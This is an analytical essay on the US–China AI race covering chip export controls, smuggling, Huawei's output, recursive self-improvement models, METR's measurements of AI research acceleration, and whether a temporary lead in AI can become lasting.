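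Anthropic also disputes that selling American chips to China would make it dependent on them. Beijing started its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the export controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. The executive wants the chips, so this is not neutral evidence. But a government that fears being cut off has good reason to keep supporting Huawei however many chips Nvidia sells.

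Huang's argument is stronger for other countries, where Amodei largely agrees with him. Amodei told Patel that it would be "great" to build data centres in Africa as long as China didn't own them. Even there, customers do not have to buy the whole stack from one country. Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. A foreign government could run Chinese models on Nvidia chips. That would benefit Nvidia but give Washington less influence than if the whole stack were American.

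### How much time slow adoption buys

Amodei accepts that organisations take time to adopt AI. He told Patel that large companies start using Anthropic's programming tool many months later than start-ups. Lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to explain it to people two levels below them and plan how to roll it out to perhaps 3,000 developers. Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from an annual rate of $100 million at the end of 2023 to $9 or $10 billion two years later. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

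Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after powerful AI, or possibly five, though he was sceptical of so long a delay. He takes the risk of slow adoption into account when buying computing power for Anthropic. If the company ordered $1 trillion worth a year for the end of 2027 and its growth came a year late, he said, it would go bankrupt. But he expects the delay to last years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected decades.

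Patel doubted that organisations were the main obstacle, and called the diffusion argument "cope", an excuse for what models still can't do. An AI can read a company's files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year, so Patel concluded that models must still lack abilities that employees have. If he is right, adoption could speed up sharply once models gain those abilities, and the country that first built such models would benefit sooner than Ding's history suggests.

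Some uses of AI also don't depend on the wider economy. A government needs only one well-equipped agency to break into foreign computers. Anthropic argues that a government could put a new military ability into use "in weeks, not years". Ding explains how countries become richer and stronger over decades, but not what one could do to another in the meantime.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 nevertheless allows that faster adoption and cheaper exports could make up for somewhat weaker models. The company adds that businesses have so far been slower to adopt China's open models than the best closed ones. But the paper's less favourable scenario, in which China is only a few months behind, is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead of a few months would be enough.

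## Can a temporary lead become a lasting one?

Amodei hopes that AI helping to build better AI will make a lead last, but he also told Patel that the other side always catches up. Both could be true if a rival kept reaching each level of ability a few months late while those months became more and more valuable.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's advantage

The idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

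In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked whether the project in front when the explosion began could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. His answer depended on speed, because the leader in past technology races was usually months or a few years ahead. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If that took decades, several projects would go through it side by side. If it took months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible. Most current forecasts of a fast transition fall in this range.

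Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement, although the model helps a company train its successor rather than rewriting itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides that work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, which includes deciding what to try. Models have advanced quickly on parts of both. On one test of reproducing published results, their scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, though reproducing a result is easier than deciding which result to look for.

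### A follower six months behind

Suppose a leader and a follower move along the same capability curve, with the follower six months behind. Capability has no natural unit, so let it mean the amount of useful AI research that a fixed number of chips can do. If capability doubles every 12 months, the follower is always half a doubling behind, so the leader is always 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable.

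Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7 and the tenth 1.6. The leader completes *n* doublings after 60 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) months, so it completes its eighth at month 49.9. The follower, six months behind, is where the leader was at month 43.9, after about 5.9 doublings. They are 2.1 doublings apart, which makes the leader about 4.3 times as capable.

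If research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, the doublings take longer and longer. The last column assumes that each takes 25 percent longer than the one before.

| Times as capable as the follower | Every doubling takes 12 months | Each takes 80% as long | Each takes 25% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the leader's 1st doubling | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| After its 8th | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.07 |
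| After its 10th | 1.4 | 7.7 | 1.04 |

In all three cases, the follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader. The cases differ only in how much the leader gains in those six months.

Doubling times also can't keep shrinking forever. Under the formula, capability would become infinite at month 60, so something must slow the leader before then. If progress stopped for good after the leader's tenth doubling, the follower would catch up six months later. The loop can therefore make a lead much more valuable for a while, but it can't make the lead permanent if both are on the same curve. For the lead to become permanent, the leader has to use the extra capability while it lasts, or the follower has to be on a slower curve.

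### Returns to research effort

Whether each doubling of capability takes less or more time than the last depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, study the case in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. They look at the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

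The loop speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If *r* is 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as much effort as the last, but the AI researchers are also twice as productive, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 1.5, the next doubling takes 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, times as much effort. With twice the research capacity, that takes about 80 percent as long, as in the accelerating column of the table. If *r* is 0.75, the next doubling takes about 2.5 times as much effort, so it takes about a quarter longer.

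Eth and Davidson compare past research effort with past improvements in AI algorithms and conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The history doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, because the human researchers had more computing power every year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their effort from that of the extra chips. The value of *r* may also fall once researchers have found the easier improvements.

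Another obstacle is that training a new model from scratch takes months. By the tenth doubling in the example, capability doubles every 1.6 months, which may be less time than a training run takes. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so both might take less and less time. So far, companies have mostly used these gains to train smarter models rather than to shorten training. A company could produce new generations faster by training smaller models, but each generation would then improve by less.

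### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for computing time. How much this matters depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up its research by adding AI researchers.

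The alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company may have to test it near the scale of its best models. Those models keep getting bigger, so the same chips can run fewer such tests. In this model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers falls to about zero, which means that adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing.

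So the same data support either a runaway loop or a hard limit, depending on whether progress needs experiments at full scale. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and the companies' research compute, so their paper is more useful for identifying what the answer depends on than for settling it.

Besides compute, AI research could run short of data or human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers both, and divides compute into chips for experiments, chips for training and chips for running the AI researchers. Human labour matters if AI can do most of the research but not all of it. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, at their old speed and one step after another. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go at most ten times as fast.

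*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. AI can become cheaper to run, which lets a company use more of it, or it can become able to do tasks that only people could do before. The paper's model, which leaves out compute bottlenecks, treats research tasks as complements, so abundant AI labour on some tasks can't fully make up for slow human work on others. A country could therefore have millions of copies of an AI model while a few hundred people still limited how fast its research went.

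### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers METR can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a follower six months behind would have a horizon about a third as long as the leader's.

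METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was one doubling every seven months, so the doublings have become shorter. But AI systems doing AI research probably didn't cause all of the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index, which combines many tests into one score, accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. Epoch notes that this was around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned more to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A new training method can speed up progress once without starting a loop in which AI keeps speeding up AI research.

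The trend in METR's time horizons looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

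A bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble AI research. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

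Data from inside the companies also look less dramatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic and acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be well ahead of the others. Still, a model that excels at tidy 27-hour tasks can be unreliable at much shorter ones within a real project.

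### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and Google

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a change in how they rate who leads a task would change the result. Claude may have taken over the parts of the work that were already quick, so leading a quarter of it doesn't mean that research goes a quarter faster.

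METR tried to measure the speed directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline begins around the time of the acceleration Epoch found, so it already includes most of the earlier gain from reasoning models.

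Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other analyses put the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

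*Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, suggested that the company might simply have trained a much larger model, in which case progress could slow again. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw the internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

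Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its estimate is still the best available. But METR says it would not be surprised by values from 1.3 to 3, a range that includes both a modest improvement and a very large one.

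Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling how fast staff work, because training runs and experiments don't speed up with them. The guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that staff would have to work about five times as fast. If METR is right, AI has already greatly changed the work at Anthropic.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who wrote the 2025 paper with Eth, divides the loop into three steps. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. He thinks METR's report strengthens the case for the first step most. The second step also looks stronger than he had thought, because progress roughly doubled while compute growth did not speed up, which counts against the view that a fixed supply of chips would make extra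 labour nearly useless. But chips could still run short later, when AI labour has grown much more. He concludes that whether progress will keep accelerating "still could go either way".

The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, is less cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 relative to historical levels. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. All the group's forecasters now think that AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Most of their simpler methods extend recent trends in a straight line or an exponential curve, so they would miss a bottleneck that has not yet appeared.

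Google, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at its own laboratory, according to its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

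Seven weeks after Google released Argon, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he did not claim that the process ran by itself. The interview covered four Gemini 4 models, three of which came out after Argon, so the company may have seen a real change. Or AI may have taken on a large part of the work without speeding up the whole process beyond its earlier trend. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it contains measurements and the interview doesn't.

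The difference between Anthropic and Google matters for any lead. Suppose one company makes as much progress in a year as used to take two, while its rival still works at the old pace. A six-month gap would grow to 18 months after a year. But the rival's models will soon be good enough to speed up its research too, if it has the chips to run them. The gap may stop growing once both companies have automated similar parts of the work.

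### How followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to make every discovery itself. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept much of the method secret. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's R1 had essentially replicated o1 by January 2025. His explanation was that companies were still spending very little on this new stage of training, so a follower with a good ordinary model could catch up cheaply. He expected this to become impossible once the leaders spent billions. His explanation is plausible, but it also implies that followers get another chance to catch up whenever a new method appears, while spending on it is still low.

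Ideas spread in both directions between American and Chinese companies. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any DeepSeek discoveries that were new to them, and Chinese companies make this easier by publishing papers and model weights. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Open weights therefore help companies in other countries catch up with China more than they help China catch up with the United States.

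American companies have also become more secretive about their research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher, moved to the Chinese company Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. If AI takes over more of the research, a company might need to share its best ideas with fewer people, and those ideas would be easier to protect.

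Distillation lets a trailing developer train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers without knowing how the stronger model was built. If the answers include reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how well a smaller model can learn from a stronger model's output. The company used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and trained smaller models on them. One of these solved about 73 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest. The same smaller model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek had full access to R1 because it was copying its own model, and an outsider who sees only finished answers would learn less.

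In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures suggest a large effort, but they don't show how much the companies' models improved as a result. No one has publicly compared one of these models with a version trained without Claude's outputs.

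Distillation can shorten a follower's delay, but it is a poor way to overtake, because a follower can't copy a model it can't yet access. A leader could lengthen the delay by keeping its best models for its own research. But it would then lose sales that help pay for its next model, and a rival company that sold its best model would take its customers. Competition between companies in the leading country may therefore shorten that country's lead.

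Theft would shorten the delay most. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains a model that can replace its researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the weights. The weights would be the company's most valuable possession when its lead was greatest, and they would be stored in a single large file. Amodei said on ChinaTalk that a thief would find it harder to build the next model. That is less reassuring if the stolen model can do the research, because it would help the thief develop its successor, provided the thief had enough chips to run many copies.

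### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Researchers can measure the gap by asking how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. Amodei made a rough comparison like this in January 2025, when he judged DeepSeek-V3 close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older.

In January 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap between American and Chinese models more systematically, by placing both on its index and timing how long a Chinese model took to match an American model's score. Since 2023 the gap had averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of "at least several months" is consistent with that but much vaguer.

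These years don't show the lead continually growing in months or China closing the gap for good. The worked example assumes a delay of roughly constant length, and that delay became more valuable as progress sped up. By Epoch's figures, progress has been almost twice as fast since April 2024, so seven months at the new pace bring about as much progress as 13 did at the old one.

The estimate covers only released models. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and companies use their newest models internally before selling them. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real gap is wider than the measured one. It would also be wider if Chinese companies tuned their models more closely to the tests. Epoch made its estimate before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so it can't show whether that acceleration has started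 to widen the gap.

### Making a lead last

A seven-month lead would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage only if AI improved enormously in that time and the leader used the opportunity. The United States had a longer lead after 1945, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The American government proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected, but the United States never used its monopoly to force the Soviet Union to stop developing a bomb. The bomb didn't help to design better bombs, so the comparison is a poor guide to how fast an AI lead might grow. But it does show that a government may choose not to use a large temporary advantage because using it would mean war.

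A lead in AI might give the United States better options than the atomic bomb did, such as disabling a rival's computers without killing anyone. That depends on how far AI can be turned into military power. Amodei hopes instead that the leading side will negotiate lasting rules while it is still ahead. But a Chinese government that expected to catch up in seven months would have good reason to delay the talks.

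The leader could also stay ahead without forcing or persuading anyone if it had many more chips. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, full recursive self-improvement, only compute limits the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A follower with fewer chips would then progress more slowly as well as start later. If its shortage made every doubling in the accelerating example take twice as long, it would complete its tenth doubling about five years after the leader instead of six months after.

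## Can chip controls decide who has frontier AI?

Amodei relies on export controls to leave China with far fewer chips than the United States. He calls them "the only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips, which would be wrong if China could smuggle that many, rent them abroad or make them itself. The controls would also matter less if Chinese companies could build frontier models without millions of chips.

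### What the United States controls

The controls cover advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the memory that feeds them data.

Most of the chip rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

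Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and finer circuits make better chips. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose some layers several times, which is slow and spoils more chips. China can still get some DUV machines and have them serviced, and Anthropic wants to stop both.

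High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor so that data reaches the processor fast enough. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all HBM.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But the ban covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Allen told the House science committee that Nvidia designed the H800, a degraded version of its H100, to fit the rules. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials writing this first version of the rules underestimated how far a company could get by combining many weaker chips. They also relied too much on connection speed, which a manufacturer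 could understate or let customers change after the sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, ended sales of the H800 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau had to remind sellers of this requirement in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

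In December 2024 the United States added HBM to the controls. It also put 140 more companies and other organisations on its trade blacklist, some of them in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

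The H20, a much weaker chip than the H200, had stayed legal to sell to China, although Amodei wanted it banned. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but then the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. McGuire thinks Beijing was almost certainly holding out for better chips. If so, it got them in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

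In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required officials to judge each application to sell H200s to China on its merits instead of refusing it by default. A seller could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to American customers, and could not delay American orders to fill Chinese ones.

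By the end of May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the licences included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after they got their licences. It is unclear how many chips arrived, because the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

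The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with chips that Chinese companies use from a distance. The law firm guide Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main provisions:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200s.
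- Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence too, unless the buyer is American.

The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Smuggled chips

Amodei never expected the controls to stop all smuggling. In January 2025 he cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He thought smugglers had probably supplied some of them, but that many were H20s or H800s shipped before the ban. He thought this mix showed that the controls were working, because otherwise DeepSeek would have had only the best chips. He also thought smugglers could hide $1 billion but hardly $10 billion, and a million chips would cost $20 billion at the same price per chip. He added that so many chips may also be physically difficult to smuggle.

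Two later cases involve more than $1 billion each. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In the other case, customs records analysed by Bloomberg and cited in *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026) show at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, going to the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The subsidiary had borrowed money from an Alibaba company. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 a chip, the Supermicro servers would have held about 74,000 chips. The Supermicro charges are still allegations, and the Megaspeed records show chips arriving in Malaysia, not in China.

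*No Red Flags*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates a much larger total. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server first, so most of the servers, by value, must pass through other countries. These figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and SemiAnalysis argues that only AI servers cost that much. It estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips.

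SemiAnalysis also says that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. Each chip needs about 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts when the rest of the server is included, which would put the total at roughly 830,000 to 1.15 million chips. That is still several times the estimate from the 2026 trade statistics. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-export from the United States, but much of its evidence is private, and it sells the data.

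If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, Amodei underestimated the smugglers. He was right that trade on this scale is hard to hide, because it shows up in public statistics, but the trade went ahead anyway.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling. In his written statement, Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He had strong commercial reasons to deny the problem, so his admission is good evidence that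 smuggling happens, but it does not show how much.

Smuggling has not ended China's chip shortage. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. Chinese buyers would not pay such prices if they could easily get enough chips elsewhere.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

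A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Until November 2026 the controls did not clearly cover this, because they applied to selling a chip, not to using it from another country. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports a bill that would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing power. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department began mapping the rentals in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

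*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, defends the rentals on the grounds that American companies earn the profits, the US government can see what Chinese laboratories are doing and cut them off almost instantly, and Chinese companies have slightly less reason to switch to Chinese chips. This is a good argument for preferring rented chips to smuggled ones, which the government can't monitor or switch off. But cutting off access to a data centre does not take back a model that a customer has already trained there.

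The November rule had large effects within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. So the United States could probably have closed much of this route earlier.

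The controls still have gaps. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them abroad. That would make sense under the new limit, because a company can run a model across many small data centres, while training works best with all the chips in one place. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

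China may soon restrict its own companies as well. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

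The Chinese draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not giving foreigners access to one through a website or an app. A Chinese company that wanted to run its best model on a large cluster in Malaysia might therefore need permission from both Washington and Beijing. The draft does not give China any more chips.

### How much computing power China can make

Anthropic's 2028 paper says that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Both figures come from McGuire's article, which the Council on Foreign Relations published soon after the H200 decision. McGuire opposed that decision.

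His method, as he explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, is to multiply the quality of each company's chips by their quantity. He took quality from the TPP figures in Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. For quantity he used two scenarios, because nobody outside Huawei knows how many chips it makes. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000. The figures that Anthropic uses come from the scenario that is more generous to Huawei, which doubles the highest of those estimates:

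| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Huawei | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Chips made by Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Average Huawei chip compared with average Nvidia chip | about 1/4 | about 1/7 | about 1/20 |

The last row follows from the other three. Huawei makes more chips relative to Nvidia each year, but its share of computing power falls because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In McGuire's other scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, so its share is about 2 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. Anthropic presents the higher figures simply as a forecast, although the lower ones would make its case stronger.

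Other estimates are in the same range or lower. In June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited an Institute for Progress estimate that puts American production for the year at the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 percent. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts a reported 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1 percent of its American competitors' output. These estimates rely on much of the same information, mainly company plans and reported production, so they could share errors. But Huawei would have to be making several times more chips than these estimates suggest for its output to be more than a small fraction of American production.

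The estimates for Huawei also measure only what it makes in a year, while China has American chips too. Anthropic's other figure, an American advantage of about 11 to 1, compares how much computing power each country's AI industry can use. Its origin is unclear, since Anthropic credits it only to "one study". It may also not be the present ratio, because Anthropic says it depends on the United States tightening its controls. It would give China about 8 percent of the two countries' combined computing power. That is plausible alongside the Huawei estimates, since China would also still have the foreign chips it had already bought.

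American licences could add about as much computing power to China's supply as Huawei does. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would equal about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, and more than China could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. If all 879,868 chips approved by May were H200s, they would equal about 2.6 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, which is more than Huawei's output in McGuire's lower scenario.

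Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, which gives some idea of what China would buy without them. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 1.35 to 1.7 million chips, all better than anything Huawei makes. This supports Amodei's view that the controls keep China's supply well below what it would otherwise be.

Chip controls are not the only thing that decides who has frontier AI. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. Money may matter too, since American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. McGuire attributes this gap mainly to a shortage of chips to buy, but Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories also lack the revenue and capital to keep up.

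### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Many critics argue that the controls will backfire by giving Huawei the customers and money it needs to improve its chips. Amodei answers that China will build its own chips anyway and that only the next few years matter.

China's chipmakers had an early success in September 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The controls aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean finer circuits). But McGuire found that SMIC was still stuck at 7 nanometres more than two years later because it lacked better machines. Huawei also got nearly three million processor dies for its AI chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which made them illicitly in 2023 and 2024.

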